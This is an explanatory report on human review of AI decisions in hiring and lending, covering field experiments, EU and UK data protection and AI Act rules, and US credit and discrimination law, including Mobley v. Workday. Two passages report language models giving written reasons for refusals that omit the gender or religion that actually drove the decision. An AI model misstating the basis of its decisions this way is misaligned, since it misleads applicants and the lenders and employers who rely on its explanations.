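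Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among lenders with the slider than among the others. The improvement came almost entirely from privately owned customers without social media accounts, about whom the model had the least data. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms that were active online. When many lenders competed for a customer, those with the slider did worse on late payment. They may have accepted this knowingly, since their orders grew much faster than the control group's. However, Costello and colleagues could not trace the orders to particular customers.

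The pattern is what the condition predicts, but two months is a short time, and many of the "defaults" were bills less than 30 days late. The researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Lenders in the comparison group often departed from the recommended limit, so that group does not show how a machine would perform alone. A supplier that talks to its customers every week also knows them far better than a bank knows an online applicant.

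### Later evidence from loan officers

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in which car loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than those underwritten by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex ones the human results got much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. *Rise of the Machines* also found a bigger gap where underwriters' own interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. These results count against the common policy of automating the easy cases and giving the hard ones to people, unless those people can find out something that makes the hard cases easier.

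*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a small-business lender in China. According to the study's slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made all the lending decisions until 2020, an AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have made them since then after seeing the AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they used "soft" information, which doesn't fit in a standard form, and less when their interests diverged from the company's. *AI-assisted Lending*, a discussant's slides on the paper, lists the kinds of information they recorded: business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations of lawsuits or cash flow. An underwriter can check most of these, but not an impression that an applicant's voice sounds honest.

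Loan officers may also need encouragement to use what they know. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. Encouragement alone doesn't give officers knowledge, so they presumably already had some that they would otherwise not have used. The same encouragement might only have led Dell'Acqua's recruiters to make more bad overrides.

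### An AI that interviews and people who decide

In all these arrangements, a person may object to a machine's judgement. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, instead tested one in which an AI gathered the information and people judged it. Working with a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, they randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the recruiters' interview guide and said at the start that it was an AI. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the conversation and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

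| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants offered a job | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered enough of the required topics | 39% | 42% |
| Applicants reporting gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and 17% more likely to be hired and still be in the job a month later. Because the second figure is larger, the recruiters don't seem to have filled the extra places with weaker people. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the workers hired this way were no less productive. The company's recruiters had mostly expected the AI to conduct worse interviews.

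Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain to better information, because the AI covered more topics and drew out more of the kinds of answers that recruiters find useful. Recruiters also gave higher interview scores to people the AI had interviewed, though they then relied more on the language test. The AI did not select anyone, so the study did not test how well it would choose. The result suggests that an employer can get more from its recruiters by giving them better information than by asking them to examine a score more closely.

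About 5% of the applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical trouble in 7% of interviews. In another set of hiring experiments, *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of the invited applicants completed an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes, and recruiters can't learn an applicant's strengths from an interview the applicant didn't finish. The Philippine results come from one company and one type of job, and a month is a short period. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended. He thinks the technology is best suited to high-volume, structured roles, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*.

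### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This standard is demanding because a combination can outperform people alone and still fall short of the AI. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, for example, improved from 72% to 74% with the AI that would have scored 85% alone.

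By this standard, the average combination was significantly worse than the better of the two. MIT Sloan, where Malone works, reports that combinations did best at creating content and at tasks where people already outperformed the AI. Only the second category is relevant to hiring and lending decisions. Such cases are likely to become rarer as models improve, except where people have information that nobody has given the model.

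Newer work in medicine is more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models. People and models tended to make different mistakes, which cancelled out. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their errors are unrelated, but only 80% when they all make the same errors.

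This widens the condition a little, since a reviewer may improve a decision by interpreting the same facts differently, without any new ones. But in those groups, no single person made the final decision. An underwriter who overrules the model replaces its errors with her own, whereas averaging their estimates would let some of the errors cancel out. The diagnoses don't overturn Vaccaro and colleagues' finding for ordinary review, where one person sees the AI's answer and decides whether to accept it.

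### What bank staff do with ambiguous cases

*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, draws on interviews with people who work in German lending. It describes a process in which a bank feeds credit bureau scores and other data into a traffic-light system. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who reviews the finances and makes the final decision. Most of these systems still use fixed if-then rules rather than AI that learns from data.

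Front-desk staff talk to the customer, help with the form and can see the score. They can't change a clear result, but they can ask someone else to look at the case. One adviser recalled a couple on parental leave who had seemed unable to get a mortgage, until a caseworker said their situation was understandable and told him to process the application manually. The couple's current income was low, but an analyst could check when they were due back at work and on what pay. Such information can justify an override, because the rules treated a temporary drop in income as permanent.

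It is sensible for analysts to spend their time on yellow applications, because near the cut-off a modest piece of evidence can change the right answer and a mistake costs little. But the colour reflects the information the system has. Applicants whose circumstances it gets badly wrong may well be rated red, and then they depend on an adviser who notices and makes a call, which someone applying online at night doesn't have.

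HIIG also found that some employees didn't know whether their bank used AI or fixed rules, or what the system's limits were, and that nobody had a full view of the process. An analyst who doesn't know which facts the score already includes can easily count them twice. The researchers consider human judgement indispensable in special cases. Their interviews show convincingly how staff use it, but the researchers did not track repayment, so it is unknown whether manually approved loans were repaid as often as the analysts expected.

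### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Someone could accept all the evidence against overrides and still want a person to decide, partly because people want to be heard. An employee who was refused a promotion may want to explain a bad year to somebody who can change the outcome, even if the answer stays the same. This doesn't necessarily require a human at every stage. In the Philippine experiment, 78% of the applicants who had a choice preferred the AI interviewer, but they knew that a person would review the conversation and decide.

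Responsibility is another reason. If a manager dismisses someone, that person can ask her why, and her employer can discipline her if the reasons were bad. A model can't be disciplined or feel shame. But an organisation may use a reviewer to take the blame for a system she neither chose nor understands. The executive who bought the model and set the cut-off often had more influence over the result than the underwriter who signed it, and is the better person to answer for it.

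Mercy means treating someone more gently than a sound rule would, because of what they have been through. A manager might keep a worker whose attendance fell far below the minimum while her father was dying, even while accepting that the figures were correct and had some predictive value. A better model would not make mercy unnecessary, because the manager isn't correcting an error. A rule could exempt bereavement in advance, but no one can list every misfortune that might justify an exemption.

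Mercy is more complicated in lending because it can harm the borrower. If a reviewer approves the man with a 75% chance of repaying because she feels sorry for him, the lender loses €500 on average, which it may be willing to accept, but he also has a one in four chance of defaulting on a debt he couldn't afford. A smaller loan, or a payment holiday for an existing borrower, would often be kinder. Reviewers also tend to show mercy to people who explain themselves well or seem similar to them, and the earlier experiments on discrimination give reason to worry about who would be left out. An organisation that wants to allow such overrides should record each one so that it can see who benefits.

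### What a reviewer can do in twenty seconds

Many reviews are much shorter than a conversation with an analyst. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who were paid for accuracy, spent about 20 seconds on each application. In that time a reviewer can catch an obvious error, such as a monthly income of €25,000 where the payslip shows €2,500. But she can't request a bank statement or phone a former employer, so she rarely learns anything that would raise the odds from 3 to above 5. If she overrides anyway, she is probably acting on an impression.

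The reviewer does no better on the other reasons for human oversight. She hasn't heard from the applicant. Her name is on the decision, but if someone asked her to defend it the next day, she could only repeat the score. She also can't be lenient because of a bereavement that isn't in the file.

A longer review can earn more than it costs. The underwriter who asked 200 refused applicants for bank statements earned the lender €15,000, or €75 per applicant. If each check took half an hour and her time cost €40 an hour, the lender would spend €20 to earn that €75. If the applicants had a 50% chance of repaying, the same savings would not justify approving any of them, and the €20 spent on each check would be wasted. A reviewer may need only twenty seconds to tell these two kinds of applicant apart, or to notice a sentence about parental leave and set the file aside for someone with time to call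 the customer.

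## What human involvement do European and British laws require?

EU data protection law restricts decisions about people that are made without meaningful human involvement. The EU's AI Act goes further for hiring and credit systems by requiring, once those rules apply, that people can supervise the software even when an employee makes the final decision. Britain shared the EU's restriction until February 2026, when it began to allow most automated decisions as long as people can challenge them afterwards. Under both EU and British data protection law, much depends on whether a reviewer who spends twenty seconds on a file is meaningfully involved in the decision.

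### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Examples in the regulation's introductory text are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. Article 22 works as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if the applicant never objects.

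Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter if the decision uses special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin.

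The human intervention in these cases comes after the decision. A lender that meets the contract exception can let software refuse a loan on its own if the applicant can have an employee review the refusal.

An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". According to guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Dutch judges applied a similar standard in the cases of four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber failed to prove meaningful human intervention for three of them. The company had not heard the drivers, and had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority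 to change the outcome.

A more specific EU directive covers platform workers such as these drivers. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to implement it.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the features and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers chose whom to lend to.

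The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that the word "decision" was broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay, which SCHUFA's software did automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly because, as the German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score itself was therefore an automated decision, since the lender "draws strongly" on it.

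The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling still allows credit scores, but a bureau whose scores have this much influence needs to fall under one of the three exceptions.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that whether the ruling applies depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The CJEU did not say what percentage of refusals would be enough. If banks refused 95% of people with low scores, the ruling would almost certainly apply, but if they refused 60% after looking at income and savings, a bureau could plausibly argue that its score was only one input.

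The reasoning also applies to an employer that buys candidate rankings from an outside supplier and can't explain them. It is less clear how far it covers a lender's own model, because the lender has both the score and the information needed to explain it, so a court would probably look directly at what the lender's employee did.

### What explanation a person is owed

An Austrian customer, CK, could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

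An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor and the ranges that led to each value. The agency would also have to disclose other scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the result. However, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is a sufficient explanation, because most people could not understand either. The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data clearly enough for her to understand which data it used and to contest the result.

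The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the outcome, so a counterfactual explanation could satisfy the law.

The word "actually" is a problem for employers and lenders that use language models. In the experiments described earlier, the models' written reasons left out the influence of gender or religion. A recruiter who passed on such reasons would give the candidate an intelligible explanation that did not describe how the software had ranked her.

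An organisation can't refuse an explanation merely by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus. At present, if an organisation claims that automation was necessary for a contract, the person affected can reply that an employee could have made the decision just as effectively. Under the proposal, that reply alone would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary.

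Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed rules to past cases. Its researchers, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, argue that Uber would have had a stronger case, because it could have claimed that automated fraud detection was necessary even though people could have done the work. The proposal could also let employers resist workers' requests for personal data when the workers want it as evidence in an employment dispute. That would make it harder for workers to find out whether a reviewer had done anything.

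These changes are not law. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, an early draft by the Council, which represents EU governments, appears to have dropped the change to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary of that position, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, does not mention Article 22.

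The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The Commission's version of Article 22 could still return in the negotiations that follow.

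### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use. In employment, its high-risk list covers AI that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. It also covers AI used to decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor or evaluate workers. In lending, it covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, but not AI that detects financial fraud or sets credit scores for companies.

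A system on the list can escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. It must also do one of four limited things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone reviews it properly;
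- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

Software that finds duplicate job applications or copies figures from payslips into a table could qualify for the exemption, but a system that profiles people never does. Profiling means automatically evaluating aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation or reliability. Software that ranks candidates by how well they fit a job is therefore high-risk, even if the employer describes the ranking as preparatory. A parser that only lists a candidate's previous jobs may be exempt, but it would probably lose the exemption if it also rated leadership potential.

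The company that supplies the system makes this assessment itself. It must still register an exempt system in an EU database, because negotiators rejected a proposal to remove that duty, according to the law firm Cooley.

### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The examples below show how its requirements might apply.

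| What the overseer must be able to do | In hiring | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice problems | Knows that the parser may misread unusual job titles | Knows that the training data included few freelancers |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Reads some low-ranked CVs before seeing their scores | Forms her own view before opening the recommendation |
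| Interpret the output correctly | Knows that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of doing the job well | Knows which debts the estimate already includes |
| Disregard or reverse the output | Can invite a candidate whom the software ranked low | Can approve a loan that the software would refuse |
| Interrupt the system | Can pause screening when rejections suddenly rise | Can stop automatic refusals after a data error |

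Article 14 doesn't require someone to approve every decision. A credit officer who monitors thousands of small loans and can stop the system might provide enough oversight under the AI Act, but the loans would still need an exception under the GDPR. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of the software's mistakes that overseers have to catch, so a provider could design an excellent screen and recruiters could still accept nearly everything on it.

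Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, which here is the employer or lender using the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

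Employers must tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system in the workplace. Employers and lenders must also tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Unlike most private employers, lenders must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and the assessment must cover how they will organise human oversight.

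Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer or lender must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in the Dun & Bradstreet case, this right doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. A candidate could therefore request an explanation even if a recruiter carefully considered an AI score before rejecting them.

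### What applies now and what starts in December 2027

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for employment and credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to help applicants before December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

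Some systems may escape these duties for much longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system that reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Cooley adds that this exemption applies to a type and model, so a supplier could keep selling an unchanged CV-ranking tool to new customers in 2028. The supplier might lose the exemption if it replaced the language model inside the tool, but a bank could keep it for years by using the same credit model. Employers and lenders that wanted to avoid the duties would therefore have a reason to keep old software.

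The AI Act's bans, including the one on emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025. Since August 2026, providers have had to design new chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. This should cover voice agents like the one that interviewed job applicants in the Philippine experiment. The duty to train staff in using AI also dates from February 2025, but the amendment weakened it. Organisations originally had to "ensure" that staff had enough knowledge, whereas the provision now focuses on public support for building that knowledge.

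The amendment also broadened a permission to use special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. An organisation must show that using the data is strictly necessary, and must limit access to it. A lender could use this permission to look for unequal refusals but is not required to. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to employers and lenders.

### Britain's wider permission

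The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. An organisation no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to make a significant decision automatically. It still needs a general legal ground for using the data, such as a legitimate interest. It must also give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

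The old restriction still largely applies to special categories of data. An organisation that uses them in a solely automated decision needs the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contractual need or legal authority. A British lender could automatically refuse someone because of their income and debts, but would find it much harder to justify an automatic refusal based on health information in their bank transactions.

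A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling. Ministers can add rules. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has long expected reviewers to have real influence over the outcome instead of routinely applying the software's output. In 2026 it consulted on draft guidance for the new rules.

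In November 2024, the ICO published audits of suppliers of AI recruitment tools, with almost 300 recommendations. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics and some guessed gender or ethnicity from names. The ICO told suppliers to process data fairly and collect no more than they need. Under the new act, the stricter rule for special categories would also apply if an employer let a guess about ethnicity affect an automatic rejection.

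The British approach makes it easier for lenders to be honest about automating decisions, since they have less reason to employ someone just to click "confirm". But it relies more on applicants, who must decide whether a refusal is worth contesting. Someone who applied for 40 jobs in a month might not ask for 40 reviews, even if several of the rejections were wrong.

### A recruiter who sees 20 of 500 applicants

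Suppose software ranks 500 job applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 20 CVs and takes part in the decisions about them. The employer rejects the other 480 applicants without anyone looking at their applications. Under the GDPR, the employer has probably made 480 solely automated decisions.

The employer could reply that the software only sorted the list and that the recruiter was free to keep reading. That argument would be weaker if she always stopped at 20, because the ranking would then have worked like a fixed cut-off. If an outside supplier produced the ranking, the SCHUFA ruling would strengthen the rejected applicants' case.

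The contract exception is a possible defence. The 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. A recruiter who spent two minutes on each of 500 CVs would finish in about 17 hours, which is a lot of work for one vacancy but hard to call impossible. Consent would be a weak basis here, as it is for face scans.

From December 2027, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will also apply, unless the tool is exempt as an older model. The recruiter will need the authority to look beyond the first 20 applicants and must know the software well enough to recognise when she should. In Britain, the employer can let the software reject the other 480 applicants, but must inform them and offer a human review. If 5% asked for a review and each took ten minutes, the 24 reviews would take four hours. The employer would still miss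 any good candidates among the 456 who didn't ask.

### A bank clerk who confirms every refusal

A clerk who confirms every refusal a model proposes has looked at every file, at least formally. Her record alone doesn't prove that she had no influence, since the model might have made no mistakes that she could detect. To judge her influence, a court would need to know how long she spent on each file, what she could see, whether she could contact the applicant and what would have happened if she had disagreed.

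Suppose she confirms 200 refusals in a seven-hour day, about one every two minutes. She sees only the score and needs her manager's permission to approve a loan. Her review would very likely fail the standard from the Uber case. If the score came from a credit bureau, the SCHUFA ruling could apply to the bureau too.

The contract exception might still allow the bank to automate the decisions, particularly for small online loans. The bank would then have to offer applicants real human intervention, and another click by the same clerk would not count. If the bank called her confirmation a human decision, it would wrongly deny applicants that right and the explanation required by the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. In Britain, the bank would not need the contract exception, but the same mistake would deprive applicants of the safeguards.

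If the clerk instead had 20 files a day, checked payslips and telephoned applicants whose income looked wrong, the decisions would probably not be solely automated, even if she confirmed all 20. From December 2027, the AI Act's duties would still apply, whoever made the final decision, because the bank would be using an AI system to assess creditworthiness.

### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

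In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that laws like these can do harm. He compared what 41 policies expected of people with the evidence on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They often fail to notice a system's errors, and their overrides can make decisions less accurate or less fair.

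Green's second argument is that such rules can help agencies adopt flawed algorithms. An agency can promise that a person will check the results, which reassures a public that might otherwise have rejected the system. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer. Green therefore proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to examine that justification and approve or reject it.

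Green wrote about governments, but employers and lenders have the same incentive, because adding a reviewer may let them avoid the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions. Courts can look at what the reviewer does, as they did with Uber, but usually only after someone has complained and obtained the records.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi reply in *Better Together*, a legal article unrelated to the hiring experiments of the same name. They accept that overseers may rely too much on AI, or lack time and knowledge, but give three reasons for involving people. Overseers may correct errors and bias, can be held responsible, unlike a machine, and can respond with empathy to someone's circumstances.

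Green's criticism applies most strongly to the first reason. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals adopted some of the AI's bias despite being warned about it. The evidence on overrides is more favourable where reviewers have new information, but none of the laws requires them to seek it in every case.

Accountability depends on holding the right person responsible, even if reviewers are no more accurate than the software. The AI Act helps by placing its main duties on providers and deployers, so a bank that gives a clerk 200 files a day can't easily blame her alone for a failure. Empathy is a good reason to let a worker explain a bad year to a manager before a dismissal, but it plays little part when a recruiter looks at a ranked list without speaking to anyone.

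Corrêa and colleagues also conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims. They criticise its division of oversight between providers and deployers and its lack of rules on oversight by the organisation as a whole. This brings them closer to Green than the disagreement about reviewers suggests. A lender could meet Green's demand for evidence and still employ underwriters to hear applicants and answer for decisions. The remaining dispute is about systems that lack this evidence. Green would keep them out of use, while Article 14 lets providers sell them if the design gives people a reasonable chance to oversee them.

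## What do US laws ask of employers and lenders that use AI?

US federal law gives people no general right to have a human decide on their job or loan application or review a machine's decision. But employers and lenders are liable for unlawful discrimination whether a person or a program made the decision, and a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. Some states and cities have added rules on AI, and several of these depend on how much a human took part in the decision.

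### Reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, normally give a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the result. If the lender refuses, it must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant fell short of a minimum score or internal standards isn't enough. The regulation's official commentary says that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. There is no exception for complex models, so a lender must be able to identify the reasons for a model-based refusal to send a lawful notice.

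For scoring models, the commentary suggests two ways to find the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each feature with the average among people at or just above the cut-off, or among all applicants. The three-feature loan model described earlier shows that the choice matters. Suppose an applicant has a missed payment, moderate debts and only one year in her job. Her score is 1.0, and the cut-off is 1.6.

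The applicants just above the cut-off scored 1.8. They also had moderate debts and less than two years in the job, but no missed payments, so the first method gives the missed payment as the only reason. With the second method, she also falls 0.3 points below average on employment, because 60% of past applicants had two years in the job. The lender might list "length of employment" as a reason, although time in the job can never change this model's recommendation.

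With a more complex model, the lender usually has to estimate each feature's contribution with a method such as SHAP, whose results also depend on the comparison group. The lender must name the real factor even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with repayment, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. A lender that used the German furniture shop's digital footprints might have to give "type of telephone" as a reason, which would be accurate but hard to defend to a customer.

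A lender that relies on a language model can give a false reason in a refusal notice without knowing it. In the test by Arcuschin and colleagues, a model's decision depended on a sentence about the applicant's religion, but its written reason for the refusal was the applicant's debts. A lender that copied this reason into a notice would have misstated why it refused the loan.

If an application scores in a middle band and an underwriter then refuses it, the commentary requires the refusal notice to give reasons from both the score and the underwriter's assessment. An underwriter who only confirmed the score would have no reason of her own to add, so a lender could use its notices to check how often its underwriters add anything to the score.

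None of the 2026 changes to Regulation B described in *12 CFR Part 1002*, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) page, removes a loan applicant's right to be told the reasons for a denial. However, in May 2026 the CFPB dropped denial reasons from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans, which makes it harder for outsiders to look for patterns in those reasons. Employers have no comparable duty under federal law to explain a rejection.

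### Unequal effects without intent

AI is more likely to cause disparate impact than intentional discrimination, since few developers would program a model to prefer men but many models can learn to do so from proxies. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed all federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations that include disparate-impact liability. According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the order also required the Justice Department and the chair of the EEOC to review their current cases and stop enforcement that relied on disparate impact.

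In an April 2026 rule, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, where it had been since 1977, and stated that ECOA itself does not recognise disparate-impact claims. If courts accept that reading, borrowers can't bring such claims under the act either. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

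Congress wrote disparate-impact liability in employment into Title VII in 1991, so the EEOC can't abolish it, but the agency has changed its priorities and withdrawn some of its tools. It was backing away from disparate-impact cases by December 2025, according to Smith (2025) in *Compliance Roundup*. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission* explains that the agency's enforcement plan for fiscal years 2025 to 2029 prioritizes intentional discrimination.

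The EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the selection guidelines that include the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The 0.8 threshold for the adverse impact ratio comes from that rule. An employer can still use the threshold as a warning sign, but a federal standard will no longer support it.

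The same day, the commissioners voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), these reports were often among the first things investigators examined. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas argues that the reports may encourage discrimination against people who are not considered minorities, and that the agency can still subpoena data when it investigates. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said it would make discrimination harder to prove. The direct effect on AI screening may be modest, because the reports counted employees and a biased ranking mainly affects applicants who are never hired.

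Rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII, and state agencies can enforce their own laws. Without a federal investigation, applicants have to obtain the selection data themselves. Except for mortgages, Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, so a lender that wants to test a car-loan model for discrimination usually has to estimate these from names and addresses.

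States have continued to bring some cases. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle several allegations. One was that its model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true.

### Mobley v. Workday

The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* may determine whether a company that supplies screening software is liable alongside the employers that use it. The federal court in San Francisco has made several rulings but has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

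Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that companies using its platform rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes of his application (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Three other named applicants have joined the suit. One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a CV with those in a job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

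In July 2024, the court allowed the applicants to sue Workday as an agent of its customers. The judge compared Workday's tools with a spreadsheet, according to Strydom (2026) in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker plays no part in the decision, but Workday's tools allegedly rejected candidates and recommended others, which is traditionally the employer's work. At this stage the judge asked only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim.

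In May 2025, the court preliminarily certified the age claim as a nationwide collective, which lets applicants aged 40 and over choose to join. The collective covers only people whose applications went through AI features that an employer had switched on. It excludes anyone the software filtered out purely on criteria the employer chose, because in those cases Workday is in the same position as the spreadsheet maker. The judge deferred the question of whether any unequal effect came from Workday's algorithms or from employers' preferences.

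In May 2026, the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants. In July, it confirmed that Workday did not possess the data, because its contracts barred it from freely accessing customers' accounts. The May ruling also let Workday keep its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match confidential, because its lawyers had used them to give legal advice. As Strydom points out, an employer can't count on a supplier's tests to defend its own decisions.

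In June 2026, the judge, Rita Lin, rejected Workday's argument that California law did not protect applicants when both they and the jobs were outside the state. She based this on the allegation that Workday had directed the screening from its California headquarters. She also let the applicants pursue a claim that the software treats signs such as gaps in employment history as proxies for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

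The applicants have since asked to bring class claims for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. In a class action, people are normally included unless they opt out, so the numbers could be far larger than in the age collective. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its main arguments:

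- Workday is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", because recruiters and managers at each employer chose whom to reject.
- Two different companies built the three disputed features, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- There is no evidence that the AI scored the overwhelming majority of people in the age collective.
- The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the available data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

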